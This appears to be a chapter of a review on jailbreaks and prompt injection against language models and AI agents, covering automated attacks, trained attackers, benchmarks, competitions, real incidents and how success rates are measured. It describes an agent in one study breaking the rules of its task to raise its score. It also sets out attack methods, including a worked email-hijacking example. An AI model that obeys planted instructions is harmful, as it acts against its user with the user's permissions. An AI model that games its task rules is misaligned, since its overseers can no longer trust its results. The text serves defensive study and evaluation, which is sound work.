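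PAIR jailbroke the then-current version of GPT-4 on 48% of 100 harmful requests, with an average of 23.7 queries per success. It never succeeded against Claude 2. Comparing that average with GCG's 256,000 evaluations slightly overstates PAIR's advantage, because the average leaves out failed attempts and each PAIR query also requires a full answer, a call to the attacking model and a call to the judge. The advantage is still very large, and PAIR doesn't need access to the weights.

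Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR. It writes several variations of each promising prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. In Hofer and colleagues' version, a run tries at most about 100 injections. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, nearly twice as often as GCG, and took less than half as long.

TAP succeeded less than 5% of the time against GPT-5 itself, but repeating the search raised the chance of at least one success. Hofer and colleagues ran it four times on 80 combinations of user task and malicious goal. Injections tailored to a single task succeeded at least once on about 14% of the combinations, and general-purpose injections did so on 30%.

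Success depended heavily on the attacking model. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of general-purpose injections against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Because of its safety training, GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write an attack, and in some cases it wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust the injection. Rewording the attacker's instructions reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

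### Training the attacker

PAIR and TAP don't update the attacking model's weights, so it doesn't improve from one search to the next. Reinforcement learning uses the success or failure of each attack to update the weights, which makes later attacks more effective. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), the reward also depends on whether the agent finishes the user's task, which favours injections that give the victim little reason to suspect anything. The trained attacker succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23.6% and 1.6% for the best fixed templates.

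*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a larger gain, with training raising an attacker's success rate on a set of very hard tasks from 1.7% to 67.0%. Given ten tries per task, the trained attacker broke 80.4% of the tasks. If each try had a 67% chance of success on every task, ten tries would break practically all of them, so about a fifth of the tasks must have been much more resistant than the average suggests.

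The largest effort to train an attacker is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The attacker and defenders train against each other, a method called self-play. The attacker edits one piece of outside material, such as a web page or file, and earns a reward if the defender obeys it. The defender earns a reward for resisting and for finishing its original task. With a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders made it look for each one's particular weaknesses.

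Early in training, the attacker, GPT-Red, wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text that looked like the defender's private reasoning, which the defender then treated as its own conclusion. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

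GPT-Red's average success rate was below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted these attacks better than earlier models did, but a model trained against one attacker may do less well against a different one. GPT-Red also had more feedback than most outside attackers, since during training it could sometimes see everything the defending model did after reading an attack, and often the token probabilities.

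### Trying many variations

A much simpler black-box attack repeats the same request with random changes. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, shuffled letters, changed capitals and altered characters but kept the request readable. With up to 10,000 variations per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of 159 requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. Claude complied with only 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text. Trying 100 variations on GPT-4o cost $9 and worked for half the requests.

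Success grew predictably with the number of tries N. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants for each model. From the first 1,000 tries on text, they could predict the success rate at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. A developer can use such a curve to estimate what a richer attacker would achieve. When the researchers sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The variations therefore make a harmful answer possible more often than they make it likely.

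Trying different variations helps because some are much more likely to work than others. Suppose half of them never work and the other half work 20% of the time. Ten tries with one randomly chosen variation would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, while trying ten randomly chosen variations once each would do so about 65% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that, for a fixed number of tries, new variations are never worse than repeats. If an extra answer to the same prompt costs less than processing a new prompt, the cheapest attack may take a few answers from each variation.

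In another method, many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern. The attack requires only a model that accepts long inputs, and it works well alongside random variations of the request. Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 variations per request to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 274 when they added the invented exchanges.

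### Conversations

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages that each look acceptable. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) uses three automated methods of this kind, Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack, to represent the state of the art. Crescendo starts with harmless messages and gradually steers the conversation towards the forbidden subject.

Attackers may not need a specially designed method. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, with no further human involvement. The attacking models relied heavily on flattery and claims of an educational purpose. When the researchers put the 70 harmful requests directly to the targets, each target gave maximally harmful answers to at most about 4% of them.

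The study's headline success rate of 97% means that 68 of the 70 requests produced a maximally harmful answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Results varied widely by target. The four attackers together got such answers from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of the requests, but from Claude 4 Sonnet on only two of the 70. One attacker, Qwen3 235B, was nearly useless because it kept explaining its strategy to the target.

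Attackers can also spread an attack on an agent over several messages. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-turn attack on a coding agent. Each message asked for a routine change to a configuration file, but together the changes removed the security scan from the process that checks new code. A safeguard that judged each message separately would probably have missed the attack.

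### Human ingenuity

Human attackers need only a chat window, and until recently they were clearly the most effective. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants attacked models protected by various defences. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people had many more chances to come up with a good idea than one search program, so the result does not show that a typical participant was better than the program.

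People can also make a failed automated attack work by rewording the request. In Zou and colleagues' study, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the GCG suffix had failed against GPT-3.5. Simple changes, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, were enough for nearly all of them.

By July 2026, AI systems could match or outperform people at writing some prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a large prompt-injection contest held in late 2025, removed the human-written attacks, and asked AI systems to write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human contestants on a single attempt, without testing it first. It did better when it could test attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. But the contest had already fixed each attack's goal and where it would be placed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge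 that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

### Attacks that work on many requests and many models

A universal jailbreak can work because models refuse very different requests in similar ways. A refusal to answer a question about weapons usually begins much like a refusal to answer one about fraud, so a suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely can help with either. To find such a suffix, Zou and colleagues summed the loss over many requests and kept only the token swaps that lowered the total. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them.

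Hofer and colleagues give a similar explanation for agents. The agent's context already contains the names of its tools and the format for using them, so a general-purpose injection only has to redirect the agent. The general-purpose injections that TAP found for GPT-5 worked on new combinations of tasks in the areas used to develop them, but never on travel bookings, which the researchers had left out of development.

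Some attacks also transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can develop them on an open model and use them on a closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on open models derived from Llama. It worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Claude 2. They suspect it worked well on OpenAI's models because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Too much optimisation reduced transfer because the suffix became specialised to the open models.

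This kind of transfer has become much less reliable. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general-purpose injections succeeded 7.7% of the time.

Attacks in ordinary language depend less on a model's internal details, but they don't transfer to every model either. Qwen3-4B often followed text presented as coming from an administrator. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text, and the injections that worked on it fitted in with the user's task. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that attacks GPT-Red developed against one defender often failed on others. An attacker who can query the real target therefore has a considerable advantage over one who must develop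 attacks on a substitute.

### AI systems that design attacks

In 2026, researchers began using AI agents to design attack algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents such as Claude Code a library of more than 30 published white-box algorithms and a program that scored new ones. The agents wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again. Their best algorithm had an 80% success rate against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens text for safety violations, on 40 requests about weapons of mass destruction. The best published algorithm reached 48%.

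Another of the agents' algorithms transferred to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The agent had developed the algorithm on three unrelated models, using random strings of tokens as targets. It succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm after tuning. The attack only had to make the model print one particular word, which is easier than making an agent misuse a tool, but the gap suggests that some of GCG's recent failures were due more to weak search methods than to the models' robustness.

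The agents in *Claudini* mostly recombined known ideas and tuned their settings, which doesn't take much originality but is skilled work that previously required an expert. They did far worse without the library. One agent ran out of legitimate improvements and began to break the rules, for example by making the suffix longer than allowed.

Agents can design black-box attacks too. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let Claude Code rewrite a program that generates jailbreaks. After each change, three judge models scored the new attacks, and the agent used their comments to decide what to try next. The project produced two sets of 200 prompts, cost $116 and took about 15 hours without specialised hardware. On models not used in development, one set had a success rate 17 percentage points higher than the best existing collection.

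Gautam and colleagues also tested how much it helped to let the agent write code. Late in the search, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could only adjust numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could change anything in the program.

Mao and colleagues wanted findings that would outlast any particular prompt. Before their system writes an attack, it must state why the attack should work and what evidence would disprove that explanation. The system saves explanations that survive repeated tests for later use. The researchers then tested the attacks on new cases against Claude Code and Codex running three Chinese open-weight models, allowing one attempt per case and no further search. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

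That comparison somewhat favours the new system, which used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to discover attacks, while the rival methods used Qwen-3.7-Max. The advantage also varied between the study's three benchmarks. On DTap, the attacks that came with the benchmark succeeded slightly more often against Claude Code than the new ones did (48.6% versus 47.6%).

These systems reduce the skill an attacker needs but don't eliminate it. Hagendorff and colleagues needed little more than a written instruction, while Gautam and colleagues still had to choose the targets, build the scoring program and check the judges against 1,100 human-labelled examples. Once such a system exists, someone else can run it for the price of the model queries.

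### Attackers who hold the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals instead of searching for inputs that bypass them. The change affects every kind of forbidden request and lasts as long as the copy does, and the developer cannot correct it. The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face suggest that this is routine. Such a model can also help attack others, because it will write jailbreaks that GPT-5-mini sometimes refused to write. Wallace and colleagues used an internal OpenAI model without the usual refusals as the attacker in several of their experiments. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore protects a model mainly while its developer controls the weights.

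## What changes when a model reads images, audio and documents written by others?

A model that reads only text happens to be somewhat harder to attack, because gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. An attacker can change images and audio in tiny steps, so a model that accepts them is open to the efficient attacks that work on image classifiers. If a model also reads emails, web pages and documents written by other people, any of those people could be the attacker.

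### Gradient attacks through images and sound

An image-text model typically cuts a picture into patches, and an image network turns each patch into numbers of the kind the language model uses internally for words. The language model then reads patches and words in one sequence. Every step is a smooth calculation, so an attacker with the weights can work out how each pixel affects the probability of each word in the answer. The attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x that minimises

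L(δ) = −log p(target | x + δ, request), where no pixel changes by more than ε.

This is the GCG loss with pixels in place of a suffix, and projected gradient descent can minimise it. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 adjustable values, and a single gradient computation gives a useful direction for all of them, whereas GCG needs hundreds of trial runs to change a single token. A user attempting a jailbreak can ignore the limit ε, because the picture doesn't have to look normal. The limit matters when the attacker needs a victim to open the picture without suspecting anything.

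In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues compared attacks through text and images. The text attacks of the time were too weak to break chat models reliably, but altered images easily made open image-text models write abusive text. GCG, a stronger text attack, narrowed the gap a month later. Audio is also vulnerable. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner made an open speech-recognition system transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose, using altered versions that were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. The attack always worked when they gave the system the sound file directly, but failed when they played it through a loudspeaker.

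These attacks need the target's weights, and they transfer badly to other models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open image-text models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). A picture optimised on one or several models jailbroke those models but hardly ever worked on others, even when they shared the same image network. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-identical models, such as two checkpoints from one training run. An attacker who optimises a picture on an open model is therefore unlikely to jailbreak a closed model with it, unless the two are closely related.

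### Text placed in images

An attacker can also write words in a picture, which requires no gradients and works on any model that can read the words. The *LLM Security Database*, published by Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, summarises several such attacks from 2026. In one study, harmful instructions drawn as flowcharts in six languages got past the models' safeguards more often than the same instructions in plain text. Another study used pictures filled with dense lettering and cross-references, and reported average success rates of 88.6% on open models and 84.0% on commercial ones.

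The small gap between those two figures suggests that this kind of attack depends little on a model's internal details. But the commercial models were GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small and well behind the best models of 2026, so the 84.0% is weak evidence of how the best models would fare. A third study in Promptfoo's catalogue tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It used images of documents to redirect agents towards actions the user had not authorised.

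### One stream for instructions and data

That third attack is a prompt injection. It would work in much the same way in a plain-text document, because the model receives instructions and data as one sequence. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But as Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, this is learned behavior and not a formal separation between instructions and data.

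An agent that obeys planted text acts with the user's permissions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls such attacks "agent hijacking". As a harmless example, suppose an assistant can read a woman's email and send messages for her. A stranger sends her a gardening newsletter that includes a request for any AI assistant to send the stranger the word "tulip".

1. The woman asks for a summary of the day's email. The program around the model puts together the developer's instructions, a description of the two tools and her request.
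2. The model writes a command to open the inbox. The program carries it out and adds the text of every new email, including the newsletter, to the sequence.
3. The model now has to continue the sequence. A summary would be a sensible continuation, but so would a command to send the word, because the latest text contains a request and the model has a tool that can fulfil it.
4. If the model writes the command, the program checks that it has the right format and that the assistant may send messages. Both are true, so the message goes out.
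5. The program reports that it has sent the message. The model then writes an accurate summary, and the woman sees nothing wrong.

Every command was valid, so no software failed in the ordinary sense. The stranger only has to ask for something else to make the attack harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email that tells the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

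Blocking outgoing messages would stop this attack but not all others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data has left the mailbox.

An injection can also outlast the conversation if the assistant has long-term memory. In an attack called GhostWriter, text from an email or calendar entry enters the memory, and the agent later retrieves it during an unrelated task and treats it as trusted. Promptfoo reports that the text entered memory 98% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent later retrieved the text and acted on it.

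### AgentDojo

The first version of AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Hofer and colleagues compared automated attacks, has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Each user task meets every attacker goal in the same environment. For the office, chat, travel and banking environments in turn, this gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

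The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. Hofer and colleagues note that it sits inside realistic content and isn't simply appended to the end. After each run, ordinary program code checks the state of the simulated accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

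AgentDojo scores both usefulness and security. The usefulness score is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured first without attacks and then with them. The security score is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refused every task would also resist every attack. In 2024, the best agents completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks on them succeeded less than 25% of the time. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

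Those results are out of date, because fixed attacks of this kind had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. AgentDojo's tasks remain useful because researchers can add new attacks to them. In 80 AgentDojo scenarios, a team of AI agents that revised its attacks broke Gemini 3.6 Flash six times with at most 25 queries each, even with Google's additional defences on, while the best attack with public code broke it twice.

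### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that organises contests for attacking AI systems, has run the largest public tests, with support from leading AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on its first contest for attacking AI agents, and Dziemian and colleagues report on a later one.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
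| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The two competitions had different rules, so their similar success rates do not show that models had stopped improving. In the first, participants could also attack directly as the user, while in the second they could only plant text in outside material. They also had to hide the attack in the second, so a harmful action didn't count if the agent's final answer revealed it. In the first competition, planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. These figures are higher than those in the table because they count successes per session.

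Models differed much more than the averages suggest. In the second competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not consistently more robust. Robustness seems to have depended more on which developer trained the model.

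Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether successful attacks transferred to other models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%. No attack that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. One participant found a template that needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can break the strongest model may therefore be able to break most of the others too. This reverses the approach of developing an attack on a weak open model and hoping that it transfers.

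The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Real attackers may still do better with multi-turn attacks, which the competition did not allow. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off, and the one model tested both ways in later experiments was somewhat more robust with reasoning on.

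*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds of the contest between January and August 2026. Gray Swan turns the best attacks into a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks for testing new models. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

| Model | Earlier attack set | Attacks from the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
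| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The earlier figures come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the later ones from Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Newer models do much better on the same attacks. But the two models tested on both sets of attacks did worse on the newer set, so a low score soon goes out of date.

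### Attackers that adapt to the agent

A test is much stronger when the attacker can practise on its scenarios. Anthropic ran such a test with Shade, an automated attacker trained by Gray Swan. On the fixed benchmark, 15 attempts at a coding scenario had a 0.3% chance of breaking Fable 5.1. Shade's latest version succeeded in 56.9% of individual attempts and broke 38 of 40 coding scenarios. Adding a safeguard that checks incoming text for injections reduced the rate per attempt to 12.8%, but with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade still broke 36 of the 40.

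None of these attacks hijacked Fable 5.1, which answered 2,826 requests itself. Another safeguard passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack hijacked that model. Fable 5.1 may well be the more robust of the two, but the comparison isn't fair, because the safeguard could have passed the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard read all the text on the screen, including advertisements. In the late-2025 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about twice as vulnerable in this setting (16.2%) as when it used ordinary software tools (8.9%). Fable 5.1 did far better, with an earlier version of Shade succeeding in only two of 2,800 attempts. In a separate test of browsing, attacks on Fable 5.1 worked 2.6% of the time without the extra safeguards and never with them. The result with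 safeguards is less reassuring because testers had developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the safeguards.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether attackers could make an agent perform a random, harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a chemistry lesson. Because the action is harmless, the model has to notice that the instruction came from a source it should not obey, and cannot rely on recognising danger. Sixteen cooperating AI agents searched for each injection and could query the target up to 320 times.

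With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, three Chinese open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each resisted the attack in one of 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10 and Gemini 4 Argon itself in 66. The attacker's ability made a large difference. Within 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash never broke Gemini 4 Argon, while Gemini 4 Argon broke another copy of itself in 13 scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safeguards outside the model, and the models might have refused some of the instructions had they been harmful. The results therefore measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart rather than how often a thief would succeed.

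Models with similar averages can have different weaknesses. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, let attacking models revise their approach over 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. A company choosing a model would need results for tasks like its own.

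A long run of failed attacks is limited evidence of safety. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant by email all failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be below 0.05% with 95% confidence. An attacker who sent one such email to 100,000 assistants could still succeed up to 50 times. Willison adds that a more sophisticated attack might succeed, and advises against using such systems where an injection could do irreversible damage.

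### Robots

A hijacked robot can do physical harm. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues adapted the PAIR jailbreak attack to a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a language model for self-driving cars. The attack often succeeded on every harmful action they tested. The attacker was the person giving the robot orders, so the results don't show how a robot would respond to a stranger's sign or a voice on the radio. The language models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 in the robot dog.

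### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image without the employee clicking anything, which sent the information to the attacker. The attack could reach any emails, files and chats that Copilot retrieved for that employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

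Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four teams of researchers that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, which operates a web browser, and an agent's stored memory. These demonstrations show what an attacker could reach, but they don't establish that criminals had carried out such attacks.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, affected real users. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use the title of a bug report to hijack the AI model that sorted the project's reports, and that this could let them steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Days later, somebody published an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. It had about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew it. Khan believes that the intruder copied his test attack. OpenClaw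 was not malicious in itself, so the known harm was small, but the intruder could have installed something worse the same way.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to attack AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Their development alone does not show that the tools have been used successfully.

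Ordinary companies may also inject prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud-computing business sent AI agents prompts asking for their operating instructions and for sensitive data from the machines they ran on. Alibaba Cloud had used the prompts to combat abuse of its services. In December it confirmed that it had sent them and said it would stop, but it did not confirm that any agent had handed over data.

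## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. When Anthropic tested its safeguards with the automated attacker Shade, 12.8% of individual attempts succeeded, but Shade broke 90% of the coding scenarios when it had 200 attempts at each.

An attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which requests and attacks the evaluators used, who judged the answers and what counted as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare it to the survival rate in a drug trial, which is an estimate of survival in a wider group of patients. It would be misleading to compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, and they found that well-known jailbreak papers make similarly mismatched comparisons of ASRs.

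### A standard test for image classifiers

For image classifiers, most of these choices are easy. Success means a wrong label, so no judge is needed, and the limit ε on pixel changes defines which attacks count. The main weakness of these tests used to be the attack. Researchers tested their own defences with projected gradient descent (PGD), and a badly chosen step size could make a weak defence look strong.

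*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which has no parameters for the tester to tune. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier ones.

1. A version of PGD starts with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls.
2. The same search runs again with a different loss.
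3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method, tries up to 5,000 queries without using gradients.

The second loss deals with overconfident classifiers. A classifier gives each class a score, and when the right class is far ahead, the ordinary loss is so flat that its gradient rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. In its basic form, the replacement is

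−(z_right − z_wrong) / (z_1 − z_3),

where z_right is the score of the right class, z_wrong is the highest score of any other class, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would make the classifier look more confident without changing any of its decisions. It would not change this loss either.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Nearly all were less robust than the papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

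AutoAttack became the basis of a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. They set ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation for each input, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier much harder to fool. The scores are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack might find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

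In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Attacks therefore succeeded on about 21% of the images it otherwise classified correctly. An ordinarily trained model scored 94.78% on ordinary images and 0% under attack. The model that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scored 44.04% under attack. The best RobustBench score under attack was 42.66% when there were 100 classes instead of ten.

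The second-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. It would have placed first if AutoAttack were the only test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses AutoAttack alone and so ranks it as the most robust model.

RobustBench is still a good measure of resistance to tiny pixel changes, although the newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's data date from 2024. It is a poor guide to whether a chatbot will resist a jailbreak, where the attacker can write anything. Bunzel also points out a loss of accuracy that robustness papers rarely report. The robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design.

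### Three benchmarks for language models

A jailbreak benchmark has to supply harmful requests and a way to judge the answers. HarmBench, from 2024, includes 510 harmful requests, 18 attack methods and results for 33 models and defences, according to *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026). Its judge is a language model trained to classify answers. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, has 100 harmful requests and a public collection of successful jailbreak prompts, so other researchers can rerun the same attacks.

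StrongREJECT focuses on how answers are judged. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, complained that researchers often reported success rates near 100% for jailbreaks that worked much less well. Their judge model decides whether an answer refuses the request, then rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Its instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), are to give the higher rating when in doubt. The judge does not have to determine whether the answer would work, so a fluent but useless answer can score well.

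Researchers can still combine the requests in benchmarks such as HarmBench with new attacks, but old prompt templates hardly work on leading models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed disguises, including ciphers and role-play templates, on two Claude models. Of the 46,956 attempts on each model, 0.17% succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. A model that resists jailbreaks from 2024 may therefore still be vulnerable to newer ones.

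Some requests that jailbreak tests label harmful are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests from an earlier study and found questions about adult dating apps and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The models in that study complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests without any jailbreak. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules. The earlier study had reported a jailbreak success rate above 80% for that category on GPT-4.

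### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 32 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 27.5% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a version of Llama 2 had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for GCG, the token-swapping attack. But they drew 392 answers to each request for their own attack and kept the one that looked most harmful, while they drew only one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot show which attack is better.

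They also sent each of the 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times without a jailbreak, with the randomness of its word choices increased, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, and the mild requests in the set inflate both figures. Even so, anyone who presents a new jailbreak should show that it does better than sending the same request many times without one.

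Real tries are rarely independent, as the formula assumes, largely because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the average chance per try is 1%. If every request has that chance, 100 tries will break 63% of them. If one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries will break only 10% of the requests. Whenever the chances vary, applying the formula to the average overstates how many requests will be broken.

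Two settings can have the same average success rate for a single try but differ greatly after many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a single try succeeded about 20% of the time over most of the range of randomness in word choice. As word choice became more random, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries still rose, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

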